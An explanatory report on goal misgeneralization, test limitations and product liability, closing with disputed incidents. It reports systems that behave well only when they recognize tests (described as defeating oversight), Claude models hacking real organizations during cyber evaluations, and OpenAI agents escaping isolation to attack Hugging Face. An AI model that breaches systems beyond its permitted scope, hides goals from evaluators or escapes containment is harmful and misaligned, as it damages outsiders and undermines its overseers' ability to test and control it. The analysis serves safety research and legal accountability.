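Even well-chosen trials can be too few to rule out severe but rare failures. To show that a system causes a disaster in fewer than one in a billion cases, a developer would need three billion clean trials. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate such probabilities without finding an input that causes the failure. Suppose a disaster requires 20 features inside the network to be active at once, and each is active in one case in 100. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. The group's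 methods have not yet outperformed importance sampling, an established technique that tests inputs likely to cause failure more often and corrects for this afterwards. For now, a developer that has run sensible tests can't do much better.

### When the examiner makes the same mistake

In goal misgeneralization, the training feedback was correct, so the developer can often use the same scoring rule in tests, which makes failures easy to recognize. On a wet test day, the company's program would have given a soaked parcel zero points, and the developer could have seen that something was wrong without a theory of goals.

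Testing no longer reveals the wrong goal when the people who grade the system can't see the right answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer questions about matters their developers can't observe. In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer grades its judgments. The engineer is always right on the training examples, so the system might learn to say either whether code is correct or what the engineer would think. Either way, it gets full marks until someone shows it code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

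Training is ambiguous between its objective and a rival one if the same behavior is best for both under every training condition. Suppose that training is ambiguous in this way, that the training method may produce any system that does as well as possible in training, and that under some other condition everything that is best for the rival objective is very bad for the training objective. Friedl and colleagues prove that the method may then produce a system that pursues the rival objective under that condition. This is essentially underspecification stated as a theorem. They derive from it that such a method can't guarantee an honest system if the evaluator makes mistakes outside training, even if the evaluator made none during it.

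The result depends on some strong assumptions. The training method must not favor any of the systems that do equally well in training, but real methods do favor some, even if nobody can fully predict which. The developers and the system must also divide the world into the same set of variables, and each question must be about the value of one of them. The result also doesn't establish how often training will produce a dishonest system, only that it may.

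The theorem is about training and doesn't rule out detecting the wrong goal afterwards. Any situation where two goals lead to different behavior can serve as a test to separate them. In the code example, though, the developer could choose such a test and still misread the result, because these are the cases the engineer gets wrong. The engineer will mark the system down when it correctly reports a subtle bug, and agree when it wrongly calls the same code correct.

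When a grader can't recognize an error, developers can sometimes plant a bug themselves, so that they know the answer, or find a new way to observe what they couldn't see before. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But planted bugs may be easier to spot than those nobody has thought of, and developers still won't be able to check some facts. A developer has a better excuse for missing a wrong goal if no available examiner could have recognized it.

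Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training too, and the system can learn their pattern, then under some further assumptions every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator. In that case the feedback was wrong, so this is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, and the developer is responsible for the feedback as well as the tests.

### When the system can recognize a test

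The delivery robot doesn't know that it's in a test, so a wet trial shows what it would do on a wet street. More capable systems may behave differently when they suspect a test, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that general-purpose models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Shah and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one system does its task as intended and another has a different goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. The two behave identically throughout training, so correct feedback can't favor either.

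We can adjust the calculation for clean tests to allow for this. Suppose the system recognizes a proportion q of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests are informative, so the limit on its failure rate in real use becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − q))

If a system recognizes 99 percent of 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/30, or 10 percent, instead of the 0.1 percent we would get if it recognized none. If it recognizes every test, the clean results give no limit. Developers usually don't know what share of the tests the system recognizes, so they can't simply compensate by running more.

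The Alignment Research Center sees some hope in the fact that even a system that is very good at recognizing tests will occasionally miss one. Such mistakes would lead it to take catastrophic actions during testing, perhaps too rarely for anyone to observe, but still more often than a harmless system would, because such actions are usually too complicated to take by accident. An accurate estimate of their probability could expose the deception even if the system passed every test. Until someone develops a good enough method for making that estimate, this is more of a research plan than a precaution a developer can take.

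Developers can also make later tests less reliable by training the system to pass the tests it failed. For example, if the delivery company trained its robot on the one test house with a wet step, the robot might learn to use a porch at that house and nowhere else. Christiano warned that after many rounds of such training, the only failures left may be those that nobody can detect. He thinks a developer that isn't very sure of its methods would do better to treat even one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

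### The same tests find confusion

The company could have watched the robot circle and then leave a box to soak if it had tested the robot on a wet afternoon, at a house beside a junction, with a car's headlights on. A separating test is a test in changed conditions, which can also cause confusion. Shah and colleagues tested their sphere-visiting agent in two changed conditions. Flipping its view revealed a capability failure, and pairing it with an anti-expert revealed a wrong goal. The tests were equally easy to run, and their results were equally clear. If the developer is to blame for a wrong goal because testing would have found it, it is equally to blame for confusion that testing would have found.

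Defenders of the common view could reply that wrong goals take fewer tests to find. A system that competently pursues a wrong goal will usually do so whenever the right goal calls for different behavior, while confusion may appear only occasionally. Suppose the robot uses the open step on 95 percent of wet deliveries but circles at only one wet junction in 200. Two wet deliveries would almost certainly reveal its use of the open step, but the company would need about 600 wet junction crossings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it circle.

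This difference is real and may well be common, but it comes from how often each failure occurs under the test conditions, which doesn't always depend on the kind of failure. If headlights on wet asphalt make the robot circle every time, one crossing is enough to reveal it. And a wrong goal can show itself rarely, for example only when it is wet and dark and a dog is barking, or only when the system is sure that nobody is testing it. If we judge developers by how many tests they would have needed, we should ask for that number directly, since the kind of failure is only a rough guide to it.

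Christiano's argument suggests that engineers could one day find wrong goals by studying how a network processes ordinary data, while confusion may not be detectable that way. With good enough tools, a developer would have less excuse for a wrong goal than for confusion. The maps from the coin game suggest how such tools might help, but they pointed to the wall when the agent was simply moving right. The delivery company would have learned more from a test with a garden hose than from maps like these.

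## The wrong goal as a latent design defect in liability law

The cyclist with the broken wrist and the customer with the ruined medicine could both sue the company for negligence, but they would have to prove that it had been careless. They could also sue under product liability law, which concerns the robot's condition when the company sold it. Where liability is strict, the maker has to pay for the harm a defect causes, however careful it was. A wrong goal that has been in a product since its release seems like a clear case of a latent defect. It is less clear which kind of defect it is, and whether the company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have found it.

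### What kind of defect is a learned goal?

American lawyers usually divide product defects into three kinds, following the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published this summary of the law in 1998. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a missing bolt in one robot out of ten thousand. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every robot built to that plan has it. The third kind is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings.

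The category of defect affects what the claimant has to prove. A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care. For a design or warning defect, the claimant has to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable design or warning would have reduced it, so these claims resemble negligence claims.

In the test for a manufacturing defect, "intended design" normally means the specification the factory works from, not what the maker hoped the product would achieve. The company trained one policy and copied it into every robot, so each robot matches its specification exactly. This weakens an argument the customer's lawyer might make, that the wrong goal is a manufacturing defect because the company intended a robot that keeps parcels dry and this one doesn't.

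The argument would work better if the company had trained each robot separately. Suppose it trained 1,000 robots from different random seeds, and 970 learned to use porches in the rain while 30 learned to use front steps. The 30 would be faulty items in a sound product line, like robots with missing bolts. If the company had instead copied one of those 30 policies into all 1,000 robots, the same network would have a design defect.

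A wrong goal in a copied policy is naturally classed as a design defect, although nobody designed the goal. In most defective designs, nobody chose the flaw. An engineer who chooses to put a car's fuel tank behind the rear axle may never have thought about what happens to it in a collision. Similarly, the robot's developers chose the reward, the season and the tests, and the robot learned its goal as a result.

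The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would make this explicit. It would create a federal right to sue the developers of AI systems under product liability rules. It defines "design" to include the selection of training data, the testing, and the usual result of the development process, "including unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". If only 3 percent of training runs produce the front-step goal, a developer could argue that it isn't the "usual" result. The claimant could still rely on the choice of training data, which counts as design either way.

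The company might also be liable for failing to warn. It needed to know only that the robot had never trained in the rain to print "for dry weather only" in the manual, even if it didn't know that the robot had learned a wrong goal. But a cyclist who encounters the robot is unlikely to have read its manual. Under the Restatement's commentary, a warning is also no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

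### The reasonable alternative design

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a product is defective in design if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks of harm, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. The AI LEAD Act contains almost the same test. Under the Act, a claimant doesn't have to offer an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable".

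The obvious alternative design for the delivery robot is the same robot trained in more varied weather. An expert may be able to train this alternative, whereas in a case about a car the expert might have to argue from drawings or build a prototype. Suppose the customer's expert obtains the company's training program, adds 200 deliveries in wet weather, and trains ten copies. Nine use porches in the rain and one still uses open steps. This is good evidence of a design defect, because the alternative only has to reduce the risk.

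The company could reply that the new design is more dangerous in other ways. If several of the nine copies leave boxes where people trip over them in the dark, the court has to compare the designs as a whole. A few wet deliveries are cheap, but most claimants could not afford to retrain a large language model from scratch, so they would probably have to show what a little extra training of the existing model achieves.

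This gives the common view some support. Shah defines goal misgeneralization as a failure that a little tuning could correct, so the definition nearly establishes that an alternative design exists. A capability failure takes longer to fix, and the alternative design may require expensive sensors or long retraining.

However, developers can tune a system only if they know what to tune it for, and the Restatement's test covers only foreseeable risks. An alternative to a confused system can also be safer without being more competent. A robot that pulls in to the kerb when its camera image becomes strange is no better at crossing wet junctions than one that circles in the road, but it is much safer. The cyclist can therefore propose an alternative design as easily as the customer can.

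In some states, including California, a claimant can also succeed by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under this test, the claimant doesn't need an expert on training methods to argue that a delivery robot shouldn't drive in circles at a junction.

### Is an AI system a product?

A delivery robot is a product, but a model that people use over the internet may not be. American courts developed product liability for physical goods and have often refused to apply it to information. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), for example, a federal appeals court held that a risk score used in New Jersey to help decide whom to release before trial was not a product.

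In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot her son had used before his death. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its messages. The ruling came early in the case and didn't decide whether the app was defective.

When a model has learned a wrong goal, it could be hard to separate its design from the ideas it expresses. When InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, it may have been pursuing a learned goal of being informative. If someone sued over such an answer, the developer would say the complaint was about words, while the claimant would say it was about how the model was trained.

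The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such, as Senator Hawley's office states in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. On August 30, 2026, the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* showed no progress beyond introduction.

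The bill would make developers strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if they had "exercised all possible care". But it applies the alternative-design test to a different claim, for failing to take reasonable care over the design. It also does not define what makes a product's condition defective under strict liability. If it became law, courts would have to decide whether someone suing over a wrong goal could avoid proving an alternative design by choosing the strict liability claim.

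Hawley has since announced another bill. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, he called for companies to be held responsible for the damage their AI agents do. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he called such agents "a product", but his proposal would make companies liable when they design them "in a reckless fashion". Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. A company that never thought about rain might be liable for a defect but would probably not have been reckless.

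A week later, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly makes software a product. It covers cloud services as well as programs installed on a device, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The directive's preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied without a commercial purpose.

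Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property that its owner uses exclusively for professional purposes doesn't count. A patient could therefore claim for her ruined medicine, but a clinic could not claim for its stock of medicine.

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to propose another design. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the reasonably foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. People are surely entitled to expect a robot that works on public streets to cope with rain or stay out of it, so the cyclist has a straightforward case.

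The customer's case is a little less certain, because the test is about safety. A robot that leaves parcels in inconvenient places is a poor product, but not an unsafe one. Ruined medicine is probably serious enough to meet the test. But many wrong goals only make a system less useful, as with the agent that collected more keys than it could use.

A "dry weather only" label would affect how much safety people could expect, but the developer couldn't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. The courier firm's carelessness in sending the robot out in the rain wouldn't reduce that liability either. The cyclist could recover the full amount from the developer, which could then try to get some of it back from the firm.

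The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said "after December 9", but the old directive still covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a robot launched on December 9. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

Member states also have to pass national laws implementing the directive by December 9. In June 2026, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft on December 4, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline.

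### Confusion is easier to prove

Under the directive, the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use caused the damage. The developer may then try to rebut the presumption.

The cyclist can rely on this rule because a robot that circles in a junction on a wet day is obviously malfunctioning. The customer probably can't, because a wrong goal is harder to prove when the robot acts competently. On Tuesday it drove smoothly to the right house and set the box down gently, and nothing about its behavior looked like a malfunction.

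A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the customer shows that the product is likely to be defective. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the company's records would show that it never made a delivery in the rain. If the company refused, the court would presume a defect for that reason alone.

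The AI LEAD Act has a rule with a similar effect. It would let a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that a defect ordinarily causes, without proof of what the defect was. Both are rules of evidence, not judgments about blame, but under them a victim may find it easier to win compensation for confusion than for a wrong goal. This is the reverse of what the common view would suggest.

### A danger known as a kind but hidden in the product

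A manufacturer's most important defense under the directive is the development risk defense. The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense is difficult to apply when experts know about a danger in general but can't detect it in the particular product.

The old directive had almost the same defense, which the European Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the European Commission complained that this would excuse any producer that had followed the usual practice of its industry. The court rejected the complaint but read the defense narrowly. It held producers to the most advanced knowledge available, whether or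 not they or their competitors had it.

That knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation, according to the case summary by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL). Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal. He thought European producers might not be expected to know of such work, but he also thought that even one isolated expert opinion about a danger was enough to make the risk foreseeable.

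Research on goal misgeneralization easily passes this accessibility test. Langosco and colleagues first released their results in 2021, and Shah and colleagues published theirs in 2022, both in English and free online. A developer can't plausibly claim that nobody knew trained systems could learn a wrong goal. But these papers don't show that any particular delivery robot has learned one.

The Queen's Bench Division in England decided a similar question in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), in which the claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood authority knew that some donated blood carried the virus but argued that it couldn't tell which. Mr Justice Burton held that 114 people were entitled to compensation, which Mondaq put at more than £6 million in total.

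In deciding whether the blood was defective, Burton asked how much safety the public was entitled to expect. He held that it didn't matter whether the authority could have avoided the risk, so the court should not consider what tests the authority could have used. He also rejected the development risk defense. According to CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, he ruled that because the risk was known, it was irrelevant that nobody could detect the defect in an individual bag. The government told Parliament that it did not seek leave to appeal because it didn't want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty (Hansard, 2001).

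### Does the blood ruling apply to learned goals?

A claimant could argue that a wrong goal is like the virus. Developers know that training sometimes produces wrong goals, even when they can't tell whether a given system has one. On Burton's reading, a developer that releases the system anyway does so at its own risk.

The developer can reply that the blood authority knew of a specific danger, while knowing that trained systems sometimes learn the wrong goal is more like knowing that engineers sometimes make mistakes. If such general knowledge ruled out the development risk defense, hardly any software company could use it, yet the EU's legislators kept the defense in the same directive that extended liability to software. Also, most of the blood supply was clean, whereas every copy of the robot has the same wrong goal. The defense is arguably meant for flaws like this, which affect a whole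 product line without anyone realizing it. And Burton was a single trial judge applying British law, so his ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU.

But the published research is more specific than the developer suggests, because it attributes wrong goals to training that rewards two goals equally. The delivery company knew that its robot had never seen rain, so it could have worked out that the robot's training hadn't separated goals that differ only in wet weather. A known danger is more like the virus the more closely it matches the product.

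In the delivery robot's case, the company loses on either reading, because an afternoon of testing with a garden hose would have revealed the defect. The readings give different results only when no available test would have revealed it.

| Danger | Known as a kind? | Detectable in this product? | Defense on Burton's reading | Defense if the particular defect must be discoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
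| Robot uses open steps in rain | Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Wrong goal that no available test reveals | Yes | No | Fails | Succeeds |
| Kind of failure nobody has yet described | No | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |

For the middle row, Burton's reading seems too harsh on a developer that trained its system on varied data and whose best examiners could not have recognized the error. The reading is more convincing when the developer knew what was missing from the system's training and hoped the gap wouldn't matter.

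The ruling was controversial from the start. *Paying for Bad Blood* (2002) examined the disputes over the meaning of a defect and over the defense. Later judges disagreed with part of the ruling. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured hip implant, Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that when a court decides what safety people were entitled to expect, it may consider how easily the producer could have reduced a risk. Another High Court judge took a similar view in *Gee v DePuy* (2018).

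On that approach, a developer's failure to run a cheap separating test could help show that its system was defective, while on Burton's it would be irrelevant to defectiveness. Neither later case displaced his reading of the defense, under which a producer can't excuse itself by showing that it was unable to find a known danger in a particular item.

The directive also lets member states restrict the defense. They may keep existing rules that hold producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, or introduce such rules for specific categories of product if they can justify them in the public interest. The same wrong goal could therefore lead to compensation in one country and not in another.

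### Paying for an excusable failure

If anything, the defense is weaker for capability failures. Long before researchers demonstrated goal misgeneralization, they knew that trained systems can become confused in unfamiliar conditions. On Burton's reading, a developer that released a system with this known weakness can't escape liability by arguing that it didn't know which conditions would confuse the system.

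The defense is also narrow on the other reading, because it depends on what was scientifically possible, not on what was reasonable. A defect may be discoverable by a test that no sensible company would have run. The company whose carefully tested robot knocked over a bicycle in a street covered with mirrored film wasn't careless, but it could have tested for mirrored streets with existing technology, so it could hardly prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

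The company would do better to argue that the robot wasn't defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a robot to cope with mirrored streets. If the court disagreed, the company would have to pay for the bicycle even though it had a good excuse for the accident, because strict liability compensates the victim without settling whether anyone was to blame.

Liability also doesn't depend on how a wrong goal arose. The second delivery company's robot failed through specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, but a customer whose medicine got wet would have the same claim against either company. The law distinguishes cases by what people could expect, what the claimant can prove and what could be discovered scientifically, and none of these corresponds closely to the difference between confusion and a wrong goal.

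### When the defect appears later

A manufacturer can normally escape liability under the directive by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. This defence might seem to help the developer of a system that keeps learning, such as the tree-chopping agent.

The directive closes most of this gap. The exemption doesn't apply if the defect is due to software or a lack of necessary safety updates, provided the cause is within the manufacturer's control. That control can continue after the sale, because it includes the ability to supply updates. Even without such control, a claimant could argue that the learning process was defective from the start, since a court must consider how continued learning affects the product's safety.

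Continuing control probably also weakens the development risk defense. The defense depends on whether the defect could have been discovered with the scientific knowledge available at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Suppose a company releases its robot in September, other researchers publish a cheap way to detect its wrong goal in January, and the robot ruins a box of medicine in March. If the company could have updated the robot remotely, it will have difficulty relying on what was known in September.

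A courier firm that retrains the robot may become liable too. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into use or back on the market, counts as its manufacturer. The firm can escape liability if the defect concerns a part that its modification didn't affect. This exception is easy to apply to a robot with new wheels and its old camera, but retraining may change every parameter in a network. Brown and Young's results suggest that the network might still keep the wrong goal, and it isn't obvious whether that goal belongs to an unaffected part.

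### Should courts treat a wrong goal as a defect?

One argument for holding makers strictly liable for wrong goals is that they are better able to bear the loss. According to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), lawmakers originally justified strict liability in Britain partly because manufacturers can insure themselves or spread the cost among their customers, and partly because injured people have trouble proving fault. If wrong goals cause one €20,000 loss in every 100,000 deliveries, the company can cover it by charging 20 cents more per delivery, but the person who suffers the loss may be unable to afford it. Both reasons also apply when an AI fails from confusion rather than a wrong goal.

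Some scholars would not make liability depend on a defect. Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat developing the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Those who carry on such activities are strictly liable for the harms characteristic of them, even if nothing they used was defective. This could protect victims of a wrong goal that nobody could have detected, but it would hardly apply to an ordinary delivery robot.

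Bryan Choi, writing about software in general in 2019, thought it unrealistic to judge complex programs by whether they contain errors. He proposed that courts instead borrow the idea of crashworthiness from car accident cases, where a carmaker can be liable for failing to protect people in a crash that it didn't cause. Similarly, a court could ask whether the delivery robot had a rain sensor or another way to limit the damage, without deciding whether the error came from a wrong goal or a capability failure.

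A system can also misgeneralize its goal without being defective. Suppose the designers want a delivery robot to leave parcels on front steps because that is quicker, but it learns to leave them on covered porches. The robot has learned the wrong goal by its designers' standards, but nobody is less safe. Misalignment is therefore at most evidence of a legal defect.

Britain may adopt a compromise for cases that are exceptionally hard to prove. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed in *Product liability* to treat AI systems as products and keep the existing defenses. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, the defendant in those cases would have to either accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50 percent, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective.

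Suppose a customer claims £40,000 for harm from a suspected wrong goal. The developer can accept that the product was defective and pay £20,000, or it can spend £15,000 on experts to fight the claim. If it has a 70 percent chance of rebutting the presumption of defect, fighting costs £15,000 plus 30 percent of £40,000, or £27,000 on average, so it should accept. If careful testing before release has raised that chance to 95 percent, fighting costs £17,000 on average, which is less than accepting. Careful testing would thus give a developer more reason to defend its product, whichever kind of failure the customer alleged. The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year.

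## Wrong goal or false belief: three disputed incidents

The delivery robot may have been trying to keep the medicine dry but mistaken a shadow above the front step for a roof. It would then have made the same movements as a robot that had learned the goal of using front steps, so a record of those movements would fit either explanation equally well. More generally, a system with the right goal and a false belief can behave exactly like one with a wrong goal. "Belief" here means only something the system acts on or reasons from as if it were true.

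The difference between a wrong goal and a false belief matters for blame, and it has come up after three incidents. A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems during tests, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### Would it have acted differently had it known?

A little decision theory shows why behavior alone can't separate the two explanations. Suppose the robot compares the trouble of reaching the covered porch, C, with the loss it expects from using the open step. That loss is the probability p that the box gets wet, multiplied by the weight L that the robot gives to a wet box. It uses the step when

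p × L < C

Suppose C is 0.2. One robot gives a wet box full weight (L = 1) but puts the chance of rain reaching it at 10 percent (p = 0.1). Another is certain that the box will get soaked (p = 1) but gives this little weight (L = 0.1). Both have an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than C, so both use the step. An observer can work out at most the product of p and L.

By Christiano's test, the robot with the false belief is the one that would have acted differently had it known the facts. If both robots learn that the box will certainly get wet, the first robot's expected loss rises to 1, so it goes to the porch. The second robot's expected loss stays at 0.1, so it keeps using the step.

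Ideally, investigators would return a copy of the system to the moment before the harm, change only what it knows, and watch what it does. Without a copy, they can look for a point in the original run when the truth became apparent. In either case, they have to pick the right fact, which is harder than it sounds.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the collision threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

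Cruise's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, covered 950 vehicles and traced the second movement to the software that detects collisions. Cruise had designed the cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay put after others. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found in its technical review (2024) that the software had wrongly registered a side impact. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

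This is a very clear case of false belief. Cruise reported that a car with the corrected software would have stayed where it was, so a correct reading of the collision would have changed what the car did. It was not goal misgeneralization, even though the car acted purposefully and the result was terrible, because engineers had designed the pull-over maneuver and the car hadn't learned it as a goal. The capability failure was in perception, and the car then followed its designed rule based on the wrong reading.

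None of this excuses Cruise for the dragging. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. But a person trapped under a vehicle is a familiar danger, and engineers could have staged it with a dummy or made the rule more cautious. Clearing a traffic lane has some value, but when L is a person's life, even a small p should keep the car still, and p isn't negligible when the car has just hit something and lost track of a nearby pedestrian. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

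Cruise has a better excuse for the first impact, because another car had just thrown the woman into the taxi's path. It has no excuse for its conduct afterward. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, which left out that the taxi had dragged her.

### Claude and the test that was not sealed

Cruise's engineers could look up what their software had registered. The most obvious evidence of what a language model believed is its written reasoning, which is harder to interpret.

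After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests.

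So the models began with a reasonable but false belief. Realistic targets gave them no reason to suspect a problem, because such exercises often include realistic details. Later in the runs, however, three models each encountered evidence that their targets were real, which gives us a rough version of the counterfactual test.

An unreleased research model did best. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. It would have been better to stop before breaking in, but the model did stop once it concluded that the target was real.

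In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, took credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. This may be another false belief, about permission rather than reality, and it may partly excuse the model in those two runs. Anthropic says more generally that models that recognized a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its description of the individual runs supports that for only two of these four.

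Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest model to classify. It uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026, and never reconsidered. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

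Judging by what it wrote, Mythos 5 would have held back if it had had the correct information. But it had already considered the decisive question and, on poor evidence, accepted the answer that let it continue. The philosopher W. K. Clifford described a similar case in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, sincerely convinced that it is safe. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds him guilty of their deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

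Suppose that releasing real malware is 1,000 times as bad as solving one exercise is good. By the earlier formula, a model with the right priorities would publish the package only if it were more than 99.9 percent sure that it was in a simulation. A date can't justify that much confidence. Either Mythos 5 was far too sure, or it gave the possible harm too little weight, and its behavior would look the same in both cases.

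### What Anthropic took back

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one of the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company is that it told Congress much the same in a letter and later walked it back.

Anthropic corrected its diagnosis in September. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company as saying that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of Claude's own statements. For the new diagnosis, Anthropic resampled the transcripts by having a model continue again from points in the record, probed the models outside the context of the incidents, and analyzed activity inside their networks. One of the failures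 it now identifies is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the assigned task even when doing so could cause harm.

In the formula, a reckless system is one whose L is too small, which is different from being hostile. The designers wanted the model to solve the task and leave outsiders alone. In a properly sealed test, there are no outsiders to harm, so "solve the exercise" and "solve the exercise without harming outsiders" call for the same actions. If Claude learned its persistence from exercises like that, this is another case of underspecification, resulting in goal misgeneralization. If training sometimes rewarded harmful persistence, it is specification gaming. The published accounts of the incidents don't show which of these happened.

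The evidence supports different labels for different models. False belief explains most of what the research model did. Opus 4.7 looks reckless, at least in the two runs where it apparently had no explanation for why a real company would be a permitted target. Mythos 5 held a false belief and took too little care about whether it was true.

Anthropic's excuse is weaker than any of the models'. Being told there was no internet partly excuses a model, but it also counts against whoever told it so. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked every connection before the tests and watched the logs during them, and Anthropic says that stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. These precautions take little effort, and none requires a theory of Claude's goals. They were also overdue. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four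 models* describes a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems in January and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

The tendency was not new to Anthropic either. According to noze, the company had already recorded one model searching for users' credentials and another rationalizing price-fixing. The affected organizations have the best excuse because they had no part in the tests and no reason to expect them, though some had weak passwords or unprotected entry points.

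An outside check on the September diagnosis may still be coming. In July, Anthropic was discussing an independent review of the incidents with METR, which measures models' time horizons. METR has since published two other works on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August. METR's November 5 report covers how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research and is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

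### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are running copies of a model that can use tools, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Many found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

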